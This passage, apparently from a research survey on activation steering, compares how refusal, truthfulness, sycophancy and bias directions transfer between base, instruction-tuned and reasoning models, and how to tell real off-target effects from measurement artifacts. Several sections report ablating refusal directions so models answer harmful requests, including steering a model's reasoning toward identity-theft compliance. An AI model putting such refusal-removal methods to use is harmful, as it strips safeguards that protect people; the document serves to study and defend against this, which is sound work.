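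Results differ among Llama models. Of the three 7B models, Llama 2 7B responded least to overlap with refusal, whereas the two Llama 3 models were the most affected in Goyal and Daumé's experiment. The experiments used different vectors and attacks, so they can't establish that the generations differ, but they also don't support treating Llama as generally robust or generally fragile. To separate the effects of family and size, researchers would need to test at least two sizes and two generations from each developer, using vectors of equal relative length and comparing the models at similar levels of target effect.

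## Differences between training regimes

Comparing model families can't isolate the effect of post-training, because families also differ in pretraining data and architecture. A cleaner design compares models that share a base model, which is the network after pretraining. For example, Meta trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model to follow instructions, and DeepSeek fine-tuned the same base on about 800,000 samples from R1, its much larger reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Training a smaller model on a larger one's output is called distillation.

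A matched comparison can support three different claims:

- Training changes the direction that corresponds to a behavior.
- Training changes how well steering controls the target behavior.
- Training changes the off-target effects of steering.

None of these implies the others. For example, a direction could change while later layers adapt to it, so that steering works as before. The direction could also stay the same while later layers start responding to it differently.

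Off-target effects are the hardest to compare, because training shifts scores even without steering. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), for example, models distilled from a reasoning teacher had a stereotyping rate of 10.5 percent on benign prompts, compared with 4.9 percent for instruction-tuned models. Each model therefore needs its own unsteered baseline. If y is a model's unsteered score on an off-target test and y′ its steered score, the effect of training on the side effect is the difference between two differences:

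D = (y′ − y) in model B − (y′ − y) in model A

### How far directions carry over

Du, Li and colleagues (*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, 2025) compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B with a third version, which another group had trained from the same base by supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies). In each model they computed a truthfulness direction from simple true and false statements, for example about which country a city is in. The three directions were very similar. When they used the base model's direction to classify statements as true or false from the Instruct model's activations, accuracy on six sets of statements was between 2.3 points lower and 3.8 points higher than with the Instruct model's own direction.

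The refusal direction carried over much less well. The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity to those of both trained models.

There is less evidence for other behaviors. Du and colleagues report that Panickssery and colleagues found similar steering vectors in the base and chat versions of Llama 2 for answering multiple-choice questions. This suggests that the direction stays similar after chat training, but only in a format where the model chooses a letter.

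Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, did the training themselves, which gives them more control over what differs. They started from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B and trained each in three ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning used 16,000 harmless instructions and 4,000 safety prompts.
- Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning added written reasoning about whether each request is safe.
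- Preference training, by a method called ORPO, used pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply.

In all three families, training moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and each method moved it somewhere different. The supervised and preference-trained models stayed closer to each other than to the model trained with reasoning. In the later layers of Gemma, for instance, the cosine similarity between the first two fell from 0.80 to 0.72. Sampling error probably doesn't explain a gap of that size, because directions recomputed from random subsets of the prompts mostly had cosine similarities above 0.9. In the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models, the recomputed directions had similarities of only 0.7 to 0.8, so small differences there mean less.

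However, some of the difference in direction between supervised and preference training could come from the data rather than the training method. ORPO needs a rejected reply for every prompt, so Nguyen and colleagues used a different set of 11,179 prompts for it.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) examines one small model, OLMo 2 1B, across its training stages. A working refusal direction was present after supervised fine-tuning and stayed aligned through the later preference and reinforcement-learning stages. This suggests most of the change happens early, although Labunets cautions that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any single stage.

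### What a borrowed direction does

Similar directions can still have different effects, so Du and colleagues also steered each model with its siblings' directions. For truthfulness, they tried to make the model call false statements true and true statements false. In the Instruct model, its own direction produced 62 to 88 percent of the largest possible change, depending on the statements, and the base model's direction produced 66 to 90 percent. Post-training had therefore changed neither the direction nor its effect by much.

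The refusal results were far less uniform. The table shows the share of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests that the models refused.

| Steered model | Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused, direction ablated | Harmless requests refused, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Unsteered | 98% | 0% |
| | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
| | Supervised | 36% | 98% |
| | Base | 95% | 8% |
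| Supervised | Unsteered | 99% | 1% |
| | Supervised | 79% | 100% |
| | Base | 99% | 85% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect in the Instruct model. In the supervised model, adding it caused refusals but ablating it did not prevent them, so a direction can trigger refusal without the model depending on it to refuse.

The supervised model's direction provides the clearest evidence that training changes the effect of steering as well as the direction itself. Ablating this direction reduced refusals by 62 points in the Instruct model but by only 20 points in the supervised model. The direction was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the two models use it.

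Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction is of limited use afterwards. But the base model refused only 21 percent of harmful requests, and ablating its own direction lowered this only to 17 percent. The direction may have transferred badly because it was a poor refusal direction even in the base model.

Refusal vectors transfer better from chat models to base models than from base models to chat models. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, found that base models refused 48 percent of harmful requests and chat models 90 percent, while both refused 3 percent of harmless ones. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, a vector from the chat model could both cause and prevent refusals in the base model. Chat training seems to have strengthened an existing refusal mechanism. The results were less clear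 for LLaMA 1 7B, whose pretraining data predate ChatGPT and so can't contain its refusals.

Training also changes a model's activations before any steering is applied. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) subtracted the average activation of base Llama 3.1 8B on neutral prompts from that of a supervised fine-tuned version, then added the difference to the base model. The base model then gave in to a misleading cue, a behavior close to sycophancy, at a rate of 0.87 or 0.88, depending on the layer, up from 0.18. A random vector of about the same length left the rate at 0.17 or 0.18. At three times the strength, the vector from supervised training also lowered accuracy at every layer tested. A vector against sycophancy is therefore added to different starting activations in a base model and its fine-tuned version, even if it points the same way in both.

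### From instruction-tuned to reasoning models

In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar tested cognitive biases such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. They wrote 470 items covering 11 kinds of bias and measured the lure rate, which is how often a model gives the answer the bias suggests.

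On the three kinds of bias to which the models were most vulnerable, steering Llama 3.1 8B Instruct changed the lure rate steadily, from 69 percent at strength −5 to 31 percent at +5. The same procedure had no stable effect in the related model distilled from R1. Liu and Sreedhar tried four layers of that model, and at layer 31 the lure rate varied by only 5 points, without a consistent trend. A simple classifier could still detect the bias from the distilled model's activations, so the information was still present after the change in training, even though steering did not reliably change the behavior.

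One possible reason is that a vector of the same fixed length was too weak for the distilled model. In some follow-up tests on that model, steering hardly changed the next-token predictions at the end of the prompt. Liu and Sreedhar therefore limit their conclusion to this type of steering and don't rule out that a better calibrated vector would work.

Their other comparisons are more informative about unsteered behavior. Among the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models, the Instruct version had a lure rate of 19.6 percent and the Think version, which is trained for reasoning, had a rate of 0.4 percent, so steering has almost nothing to reduce in Think. In Qwen3 8B, which can answer with or without a chain of thought, the representation of the bias before the reply did not transfer between the two modes. Both modes use the same weights, so even the prompt format can change which direction is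 useful.

The abstract reports counts of incoherent outputs, with none in Llama, but mentions no tests of knowledge or other safety behaviors. The study therefore provides evidence about target effects but can't show whether reasoning training makes steering more or less specific.

Steering vectors do not always transfer poorly to reasoning models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning often kept part of their benefit when moved to a closely related model.

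Refusal steering also works in reasoning models, although less reliably than in chat models. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) ablated refusal directions in the R1-distilled Llama, an R1-distilled Qwen model, Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. They derived one direction from the end of the prompt and another from the chain of thought. They then scored compliance from 0 to 1 on 24 requests that all four models normally refused. In the distilled Llama, ablating the chain-of-thought direction raised compliance to 0.89, while ablating the end-of-prompt direction raised it only to 0.29.

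A model can still switch between complying and refusing during its chain of thought, which may explain that gap. In the distilled Llama, the outcome sometimes depended on the first sentence of the reasoning. When Yamaguchi and colleagues made the reasoning start by working out how someone might commit identity theft, the model nearly always complied, but it always refused when the reasoning started by noting that someone was asking about this. In the other three models, the end-of-prompt direction worked slightly better, so the best place to extract a direction also differs between reasoning models.

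### Training aimed at refusal itself

Developers can also train a model specifically to resist the removal of refusal. One approach is latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations during fine-tuning so that it learns to behave well despite the disturbance. (Its abbreviation, LAT, also stands for an unrelated steering method in SteeringSafety.)

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Llama 2 7B Chat: the standard model, one trained with disturbances to the token embeddings, and one trained with disturbances to the residual stream at layer 4. In the standard model, the two main components accounted for 54 percent of the variance in the differences between activations on harmful and harmless prompts. After latent adversarial training they accounted for about 74 percent, mainly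 because the second component's share grew from 5 to 20 percent.

Latent training concentrated refusal, although Abbas and colleagues had expected it to scatter refusal across many directions. When they ablated each model's own refusal direction, the standard model still refused 20.4 percent of harmful requests, the embedding version 38.1 percent and the latent version 16.9 percent. The embedding version was clearly more robust, but the gap between the other two is small enough to be chance on 520 requests. The data therefore don't firmly establish that latent training made the model more vulnerable to its own direction. However, the latent version's direction was the most effective of those tested against all three models.

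Labunets explains how ordinary refusal training could produce such a concentrated direction. Consider the first token of a refusal. If r is that token, training pushes the final activation along

w_r − Wp

where w_r is the output vector for r, and Wp is the average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. If every refusal in the training data begins with "I'm sorry", the term w_r is the same each time and the pushes pile up along one direction.

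Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, the number of directions a set of vectors is effectively spread over. For the first tokens of the refusals, it equals 1/f, where f is the share of refusals that begin with the most common token. The stable rank is therefore 1.25 if 80 percent of refusals begin with the same token, and 4 if four opening tokens are equally common. In fine-tuning experiments on OLMo 2 1B, models with more varied refusal openings had higher stable ranks in their activations, and ablating a single direction removed less of the refusal.

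Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result by making refusals longer. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and two small Qwen2.5 models on replies that justify refusing in detail before declining, which spreads the refusal signal over many tokens. The models kept refusing at high rates after ablation.

These defenses reduce the target effect of ablation, but their influence on its side effects is harder to predict. An attacker who needs to remove several directions instead of one might damage more of the model's other abilities, but the experiments on varied and longer refusals tested only how well refusal survives. Abbas and colleagues noticed an unusually high rate of invalid replies when they ablated refusal at layers 2 to 4 of the latent version, which hints at such damage.

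### Direct evidence on off-target effects

There is some direct evidence that training changes the off-target effects of steering on general ability. We found no study that compares the effects on safety behaviors, such as sycophancy, honesty, hallucination and bias, in models trained differently from the same base model.

Yamaguchi and colleagues report that ablating refusal typically lowered their reasoning models' scores by 5 to 30 percent in relative terms on competition mathematics, expert-level science questions and a set of hard reasoning tasks. They contrast these losses with the small ones in Arditi and colleagues' chat models. But the chat models took easier tests that mostly require less written reasoning. The selection methods also differed. Arditi and colleagues filtered their directions for small side effects, while Yamaguchi and colleagues chose the layer that best removed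 refusal while keeping most replies coherent and complete. The larger losses could therefore come from the tests or the selection rather than from reasoning training. Running the same procedure on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct would have provided a matched control for the distilled Llama.

Collapse also affects some of Yamaguchi and colleagues' refusal results. With the end-of-prompt direction, 40 percent of GPT-OSS 20B's outputs never finished, compared with 2 percent before steering. They gave unfinished outputs a compliance score of zero, so the average was 0.56. The average among finished outputs must have been about 0.94, so the direction removed refusal well when the model finished its output.

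The study by Nguyen and colleagues comes closest to the design that the third claim requires. They steered their models toward refusal and tested them on 250 jailbreak prompts and 200 MMLU questions. For Gemma and Qwen, the table gives results for steering at strength 20 in the layers where the refusal direction is longest relative to the activations. For Llama, it gives results at strength 5, because the models could barely answer at strength 10.

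| Base model | Training | Attack success, unsteered → steered | MMLU, unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Supervised | 43.2% → 35.2% | 52.5% → 53.0% |
| | With reasoning | 36.0% → 17.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% |
| | Preference | 3.2% → 2.8% | 45.0% → 47.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Supervised | 32.8% → 5.6% | 59.0% → 30.0% |
| | With reasoning | 32.4% → 30.8% | 64.5% → 59.0% |
| | Preference | 16.4% → 7.6% | 49.5% → 34.0% |
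| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised | – | 35.5% → 16.5% |
| | With reasoning | – | 31.5% → 24.5% |
| | Preference | – | 28.5% → 11.5% |

In Gemma, steering reduced attack success more than twice as much after reasoning-augmented training as after supervised training, and MMLU scores hardly changed in either case.

Steering barely affected either knowledge or attack success in the Qwen model with reasoning-augmented training. The steering may therefore have been too weak to damage the model's knowledge, rather than the training having protected it.

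The supervised and preference-trained Qwen models allow a fairer comparison because steering had similar target effects on both. At strength 10, steering cut the supervised model's attack success from 32.8 to 15.6 percent, a fall of 0.97 in log-odds, and raised its MMLU score by half a point. The preference-trained model needed strength 20 for a slightly smaller fall of 0.87, and lost 15.5 points on MMLU. This is the best evidence that training can change steering's off-target effects even when its target effects are similar.

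The evidence is still weak because each figure comes from a single run and the two models had different training data. At strength zero, the preference-trained Qwen scored 49.5 percent on MMLU in this series and 57.0 percent in another, so the testing setup alone can shift a score by 7.5 points. The extra MMLU loss also depended on which layers were steered. When Nguyen and colleagues steered the layers with the greatest causal effect on refusal, attack success in the preference-trained model fell from 18.8 to 8.4 percent, while MMLU fell by only half a point.

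The Llama results are harder to interpret because all three models began close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. At strength 10, two of them scored zero because they had stopped giving usable answers, so those scores are not evidence of lost knowledge. At strength 5, the supervised model lost 12 points more than the one trained with reasoning. With 200 questions per score, the standard error of that gap is about 6 points if the scores are treated as independent, so the difference is suggestive at most.

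Nguyen and colleagues also steered two models away from refusal to reduce over-refusal, and attacks succeeded more often as a side effect. In the preference-trained Gemma, over-refusal fell by 11 points and attack success rose by 1. In the supervised Qwen, over-refusal fell by 20 points and attack success rose by 8. These two models differ in both base and training, so this comparison, like one between families, can't isolate the effect of training. Nguyen and colleagues have released their models, and running SteeringSafety's tests on all nine would provide the missing matched comparison.

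## Telling real off-target effects from measurement artifacts

An apparent off-target effect can mislead in two ways. The score may change even though the behavior hasn't, for example because the steered model now favors answer B on multiple-choice questions. Or the behavior may change, but almost any vector of similar strength would have changed it. Developers still have to deal with this second kind of off-target effect, but it isn't evidence that the model links the affected behavior to the one being steered.

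### What an average can hide

Reliability studies mostly examine the target behavior, where errors are easier to recognize because researchers know which way the score should move. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, applied CAA to Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 datasets of two-option questions. Their measure uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

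m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

Here y⁺ is the answer that shows the behavior and y⁻ is the opposite answer. For each question, they steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to m. A positive slope means the vector works as intended on that question. The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half were negative.

An average can hide effects that differ between questions. Suppose steering raises m by 2 on 70 of 100 questions and lowers it by 3 on the other 30. The average change is +0.5, which looks like a small, steady improvement, although m did not change by that amount on any question.

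*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff et al., 2025) found the same problem in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets. Steering moved the logits the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3 to 50 percent across datasets. A vector unrelated to the behavior should move them the wrong way on about 50 percent. Logits don't depend on random sampling, so these reversals aren't sampling noise, but some may be too small to change the model's answer.

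Opposite changes on different prompts can hide an off-target effect. If a vector makes a model answer 10 harmful requests that it used to refuse, and refuse 10 that it used to answer, the attack success rate stays the same. SteeringSafety's entanglement score doesn't detect this either, because it squares the change in each dataset's average, after the changes on single prompts have canceled out. Researchers would have to count the prompts that changed in each direction.

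Braun and colleagues also found that vectors had larger effects and fewer reversals when the examples used to build them had two properties, both of which researchers can check before steering. The first is directional agreement, meaning that the activation differences of the individual pairs point in much the same direction as their average. The second is separation, meaning that the activations for the two kinds of answer overlap little along the vector.

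Braun and colleagues tried seven formats for the training prompts, and all produced the target behavior about equally well on average. But vectors trained with different formats for the same behavior had cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. Vectors that differ this much could have different side effects, so an off-target result from one format may not hold for another.

In a later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) argues that the failures occur because CAA adds the same shift to every prompt, which can only work well if the behavior roughly follows a single direction. The evidence comes from one model and multiple-choice questions.

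### When a letter looks like a behavior

Some of the variation between questions comes from the answer format. Suppose a vector raises the intended behavior by β and also raises the letter A relative to B by δ, regardless of what the answers contain. The logit difference then changes by β + δ on questions where A shows the behavior, and by β − δ where B does. If A shows the behavior in a share p of the questions, the average change is

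β + (2p − 1) δ

With β = 0, δ = 1 and p = 0.7, the test would show a gain of 0.4 even though the behavior hasn't changed. Balancing the letters (p = 0.5) corrects the average, but half the questions still move in the wrong direction whenever δ is larger than β.

Tan and colleagues found a bias of this kind even though they had balanced the letters when building their vectors and, in the datasets with yes-or-no answers, had also balanced which word stood for the behavior. Steering still worked better when the behavior had a particular label, such as B for accepting correction or A for self-awareness, and "Yes" was generally easier to promote than "No". These labels explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

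Tan and colleagues point out that the bias is in how far steering moves the answer, not in where the answer starts, so the usual remedy of subtracting the unsteered model's preference for a letter can't help here. It would be better to ask every question twice, swapping the options the second time. The average of the two changes from steering gives β, and half their difference gives δ.

The same risk applies to off-target tests that use answer letters, including MMLU. When O'Brien and colleagues amplified a refusal feature, Phi-3 Mini chose option C far more often than any other. If C had been the correct answer unusually often, this bias would have inflated the model's score and hidden part of the damage.

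### Control directions

Researchers use three kinds of control directions, and each is meant to rule out more than the one before:

- A random vector of equal length tests whether any push of that size would have the same effect.
- A shuffled-label vector uses the original examples and calculation, but the researcher first swaps the two answers in each pair with a probability of one half. It tests whether the labels matter, or only the kind of text in the examples.
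- A random vector with matched KL divergence tests whether any equally disruptive push would do. The researcher adjusts its strength until it changes the model's next-token predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does.

The third control is needed because vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees. For weak steering at strength c, the divergence is approximately

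KL ≈ ½ c² f

where f measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to that direction. If f is four times as large for the real vector as for a random one, the random vector needs twice the strength to match it.

Raj used all three controls on the 109 different steering settings his selection rule produced, with 20 control vectors of each kind per setting. On new questions, the real vectors raised the average probability of the intended answer by 0.124.

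| Control | Average effect | Settings in which the real vector exceeded the controls' 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | 0.001 | 105 of 109 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 79 of 109 |
| Random, matched KL | 0.003 | 92 of 109 |

The controls' near-zero average effects are weaker evidence than they appear. A random vector, or one computed from shuffled labels, is as likely to occur as its opposite. If opposite vectors have opposite effects, the controls' effects average out to zero however large they are individually.

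The last column avoids this problem. If the real vectors were no different from their controls, they would pass its test in roughly 8 of the 109 settings by chance. They passed far more often than that against every control, so the effects depend on the learned directions. They passed least often against shuffled labels, especially in Llama 3.1, where the real vector passed in only 17 of 32 settings.

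These controls measured effects on the target behaviors, so they don't show whether the GSM8K losses Raj found were specific to the vectors. A developer could test this by running the same control vectors on GSM8K.

### Why shuffled labels can preserve the vector

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, August 2026) explains why the shuffled-label control is so hard to beat. The researchers built a CAA vector against sycophancy in Qwen3 14B and compared it with 320 controls of each of three kinds: random vectors, random vectors within the eight directions along which the activations vary most, and vectors built from shuffled labels. They matched every vector for KL divergence on neutral prompts and fixed the pass criteria before seeing the results.

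The real vector raised the logit difference by 4.23 on average.

| Control | Standard deviation of cosine with the real vector | Cosine of 0.5 or more | 95th percentile of effects | Controls with a larger effect than the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random within eight main directions | 0.338 | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

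A quarter of the shuffled-label vectors still pointed largely the same way as the real vector. All four that outperformed the real vector had cosine similarities with it between 0.80 and 0.93.

For example, suppose there are 100 pairs, and each pair's activation difference has a component of 6 along a shared direction and 8 along directions of its own. Averaging the correctly labeled pairs keeps the 6 and shrinks the pair-specific part to about 8/√100, or 0.8. With shuffled labels, the shared parts mostly cancel too, typically leaving about 6/√100, or 0.6, with a random sign. Combined with the pair-specific 0.8, this makes the control about 1 unit long. When the researcher scales it up to match the real vector, the shared part grows too.

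More examples don't help. With 10,000 pairs the two parts shrink to 0.06 and 0.08, and the typical cosine is still 0.6. Luo, Liang and Xuan express it as

A = √(mean of (dᵢ · u)²) / √(mean of |dᵢ|²)

where dᵢ is the activation difference for pair i and u is the real vector scaled to length 1. A approximates the standard deviation of the controls' cosine similarities. It predicted 0.606 for the main experiment, close to the measured 0.577. In simulations covering three sets of examples at seven layers each, the share of controls with a cosine of 0.5 or more ranged from 15 to 48 percent. All of those examples came from Qwen models.

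A is large when the individual differences agree with their average, and Braun and colleagues found this same agreement in the most reliable vectors. The shuffled-label control is therefore likely to differ least from the real vector when steering works best.

The statistical test remains valid even when the shuffled control vectors resemble the real one. It assumes that the labels are meaningless, so the answers in each pair could equally well have been swapped, and the real vector is just another draw from the shuffled ones. Under that assumption, the p-value for the average effect was 0.016, which missed the study's strict threshold of 0.01.

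The controls that outperformed the real vector were near copies of it, so the result doesn't show that vectors without the behavior's meaning work equally well. Beating such controls is also stronger evidence than it first appears. Both points apply to Raj's results, because he shuffled labels in the same way. His 79 successes remain valid, but some of the 30 failures may have occurred because the controls kept much of the real vector.

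A further check suggests that the whole *SteerCheck* test could miss real effects. Luo, Liang and Xuan built artificial vectors with known cosine similarities to the direction that raises the behavior score fastest. In a smaller version of the test, a vector needed a cosine of at least 0.20 to pass against all three controls, but the real vector's cosine was only 0.15.

The real vector also failed a separate requirement about the questions it affected least. Seven of the 128 test questions moved the wrong way by at least 1.5, which can't be seen from the average of +4.23. The study couldn't show that this result was better than the controls.

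*Does Steering Break Your Model?* uses a related control, which randomly divides all the training examples into two groups and subtracts one group's average from the other's. This probably preserves less of the real vector, because breaking up the pairs leaves differences in topic that pairing would have canceled.

### How much a random direction does

Random directions in the *SteerCheck* experiment still raised the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the real vector's effect. If opposite vectors had opposite effects, this average would have been close to zero. Disturbing the model in almost any direction therefore seems to have made it less sycophantic on this test. *Playing Devil's Advocate* also found that random vectors reduced sycophancy in Qwen3 32B.

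Direction still mattered a great deal, since reversing the real vector changed the score by −3.90 instead of +4.23. But vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real vector produced 73 percent of its effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.5 produced 85 percent. Outperforming random directions therefore doesn't prove that a vector is the one direction for a behavior. These percentages pool different kinds of control in one layer of one model, so they may not apply elsewhere.

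Ong and colleagues got a near-zero result for random directions, but their control covered only six cases and one random seed. Korznikov and colleagues found that random directions can weaken refusal.

Both findings can be true, because a control across general behaviors could easily miss a change that appears only when a model is close to answering a harmful request. To show that Xiong and colleagues' JSON vector weakens refusal because of its meaning, researchers would have to compare it with random vectors on the same harmful requests.

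### Choosing an answer and writing one

A vector can change the probabilities of two prepared answers without changing what the model would write. Raj tested this by having his four models answer 24 prompts for each of three behaviors, with settings he had chosen on multiple-choice questions. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated each reply from 0 to 4 for the target behavior, with no information about how the reply had been produced.

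The last two columns of the table separate the effect of the vector's direction from the effect of steering in general. If s₋, s₀ and s₊ are the scores with the behavior suppressed, unsteered and promoted, then

directional part = (s₊ − s₋) / 2

general part = (s₊ + s₋) / 2 − s₀

| Behavior | Suppressed | Unsteered | Promoted | Directional part | General part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
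| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

The split is rough because the selected strengths could differ between the two directions. Even so, only sycophancy changed as expected from the multiple-choice results. Suppressing refusal worked, but trying to promote it lowered the score slightly.

Hallucination increased by about the same amount whether Raj steered toward it or away from it. A researcher who tested only one direction would have wrongly concluded that the vector worked or that it backfired, depending on the direction. Reversing the sign takes little extra work and would have exposed either mistake. The increase common to both directions could come from a loss of accuracy that any steering at this strength causes.

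In a forced-choice test, the average score for the correct answer can also rise without the model choosing it more often. Luo, Liang and Xuan wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one with a user who is wrong and one with a user who is right. On one of their measures, steering Qwen3 14B raised the average score for the correct answer when the user was wrong, but the number of correct choices fell from 51 to 50. The steered model had become more confident in correct answers it already gave, or less confident in wrong ones.

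The paired prompts also revealed a second problem. Luo, Liang and Xuan tested two models, Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with two scoring methods each. Steering raised the correct answer's score in all four combinations when the user was wrong, but in three it also lowered that score by more than the study allowed when the user was right. This looks like general opposition to the user, as with the anti-sycophancy vectors that made Llama models reject true claims. The examples used to build the vectors may have encouraged it. In one set, the desired answer always begins with "No" and the undesired one with "Yes", so a vector could encode the word instead of the reason for disagreeing.

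DeepSeek had failed the paired test with both scoring methods, while Qwen had passed it with one. The results were almost reversed when the models wrote their own replies and three people rated them. DeepSeek stated the correct fact in 11 more of the 64 cases when the user was wrong, and in 2 more when the user was right. Qwen gained only one case. This shows that the test format can determine which model appears to benefit, but the experiment doesn't test long answers because the replies were limited to 64 tokens.

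### Automatic judges

Most free-text studies use another language model to score replies. Luo, Liang and Xuan checked their judge, Gemma 3 27B, against human ratings of 1,368 replies. Its macro-F1 score was 0.562, below their required minimum of 0.80.

An F1 score combines the share of a category's members that the judge finds with how often the judge is right when it assigns that category. Macro-F1 averages these scores, giving rare categories the same weight as common ones. Equal weighting matters here because the raters found that 1,141 of the replies stated the correct fact, so a judge that labeled every reply correct would agree with them 83 percent of the time without catching a single false statement. The actual judge's macro-F1 on this question was only 0.405.

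Because of this failure, the judge's 246,528 labels, which would have allowed a comparison with the controls in free text, can't support firm conclusions. The human results and the experiments scored from logits are unaffected. The failure concerns one model and one set of categories, so it doesn't show that all automatic judges are unreliable.

Few of the judges used in other studies have passed a comparable test. Raj did not check his judge against human ratings. In Ong and colleagues' study, a second model agreed closely with the main judge, with a rank correlation of 0.93 on the replies both scored, but the main judge agreed less consistently with a human rater. One of the researchers rated 20 replies for each of 15 behaviors by correcting a language model's draft ratings, without seeing the judge's scores. The rank correlations between these ratings and the judge's scores ranged from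 0.30 to 1.00, and only four behaviors reached the study's threshold of 0.70.

A judge may also give related behaviors similar scores because their definitions overlap. Ong and colleagues tested this on unsteered replies. The strongest shared pattern explained 9 to 10 percent of the variance there, compared with about 64 percent in the effects of steering. The main pattern also remained after they removed the statistical effect of reply length from the judge's scores. The pattern therefore seems to come from steering rather than from the scoring system.

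### Prompts that give a behavior no chance to appear

A score of zero change is weak evidence that steering has no effect if the behavior couldn't have changed. For example, a model that already refuses every plain harmful request can't refuse more of them. Ong and colleagues reduced this risk by averaging over six kinds of prompts.

Averaging over several kinds of prompts gives each behavior some chance to appear, but it doesn't show where a side effect occurs. When Ong and colleagues recomputed their results separately on two halves of the prompts, the overall effects of one behavior on another were fairly stable, with rank correlations from 0.73 to 0.86, but the differences between kinds of prompts were not. In Gemma-3-4B, the part of each effect specific to one kind of prompt had a correlation of only 0.28 between the halves. Their data are therefore much better evidence that an effect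 exists than that its strength differs between, say, coding and emotional support.

Even a well-chosen set of prompts may not resemble those a deployed model receives. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behavior to the system prompt or the user's message. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually still worked, but less well on average, especially in Qwen. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly on the original and altered prompts. This is a limitation because people mostly steer a model to make it do something it wouldn't normally do.

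Raj found a similar loss when he changed the subject of the questions. He built sycophancy vectors from questions about language-processing research and tested them on questions about politics, and vice versa. The vectors moved the answers the intended way in 14 of 16 cases, but the evidence was clear in only nine. Among the nine cases with a clear effect on the original subject, the median vector kept 46.5 percent of that effect on the new subject. Off-target effects could also shrink or grow on new prompts, so researchers need to measure them there too.

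*Does Steering Break Your Model?* describes FaithSteer-BENCH, a 2026 benchmark by Ding and colleagues that tests whether a method controls the target under normal conditions, preserves the model's abilities and keeps working when conditions change. The benchmark fixes one calibrated strength for each method in advance, much as a developer has to choose a single setting for deployment, so it can't show whether a slightly weaker setting would have avoided most of the damage. It also leaves out side effects on safety and language quality, so a good result wouldn't rule out most of the off-target effects discussed here.

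### What a study should report

For readers to judge a claimed off-target effect, a study needs to report at least:

1. The steering strength relative to a typical activation, the KL divergence on neutral text, the rule used to choose the strength, and the share of replies that remained coherent.
2. The unsteered score on the off-target test, and the number of prompts that changed in each direction as well as the average.
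3. The results with the vector's sign reversed.
4. The results with answer options in both orders, if the test uses letters. A test of sycophancy also needs users who are right and users who are wrong.
5. The range of effects from random directions with matched KL divergence, measured on the same off-target test. With N controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), so 20 controls can barely support a claim at the 5 percent level. If the study also shuffles labels, it should give the controls' cosine similarities to the real vector.
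6. A free-text test, with the judge's agreement with human raters shown separately for each category.

A study that finds no off-target effect should state the smallest effect it could have detected on prompts where the unsteered model sometimes shows the behavior. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the vector had no off-target effect or the test was too insensitive to detect one.

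## Methods that reduce off-target effects

Researchers have tried to reduce off-target effects by choosing gentler settings, steering fewer prompts, editing the vector and retraining the model. These methods all preserve some ability that ordinary steering loses. It is less clear whether they protect other safety behaviors, because researchers have tested a wide range of those behaviors for only two methods, filtering and gating.

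### Filtering out disruptive settings

The method that takes the least computation is to reject settings that change the model's predictions too much on ordinary prompts. Siu and colleagues tested each combination of layer and strength on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They compared the steered and unsteered next-token predictions at the end of each prompt, and rejected the combination if the average KL divergence exceeded 0.1. They then chose the remaining combination with the largest effect on the target behavior.

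Repeating the search without the filter strengthened the target effects on refusal and hallucination, but often more than doubled entanglement. In Gemma 2 2B, where every DIM direction for refusal had failed the filter, the best unfiltered direction raised the attack success rate to 72.3 percent.

The filter changed the selected setting in only 18 of the 75 combinations of model, method and target, and nine of those were in Llama. In Qwen2.5 7B, the same five refusal settings were selected with and without the filter, so it can't have reduced the side effects of removing refusal in that model.

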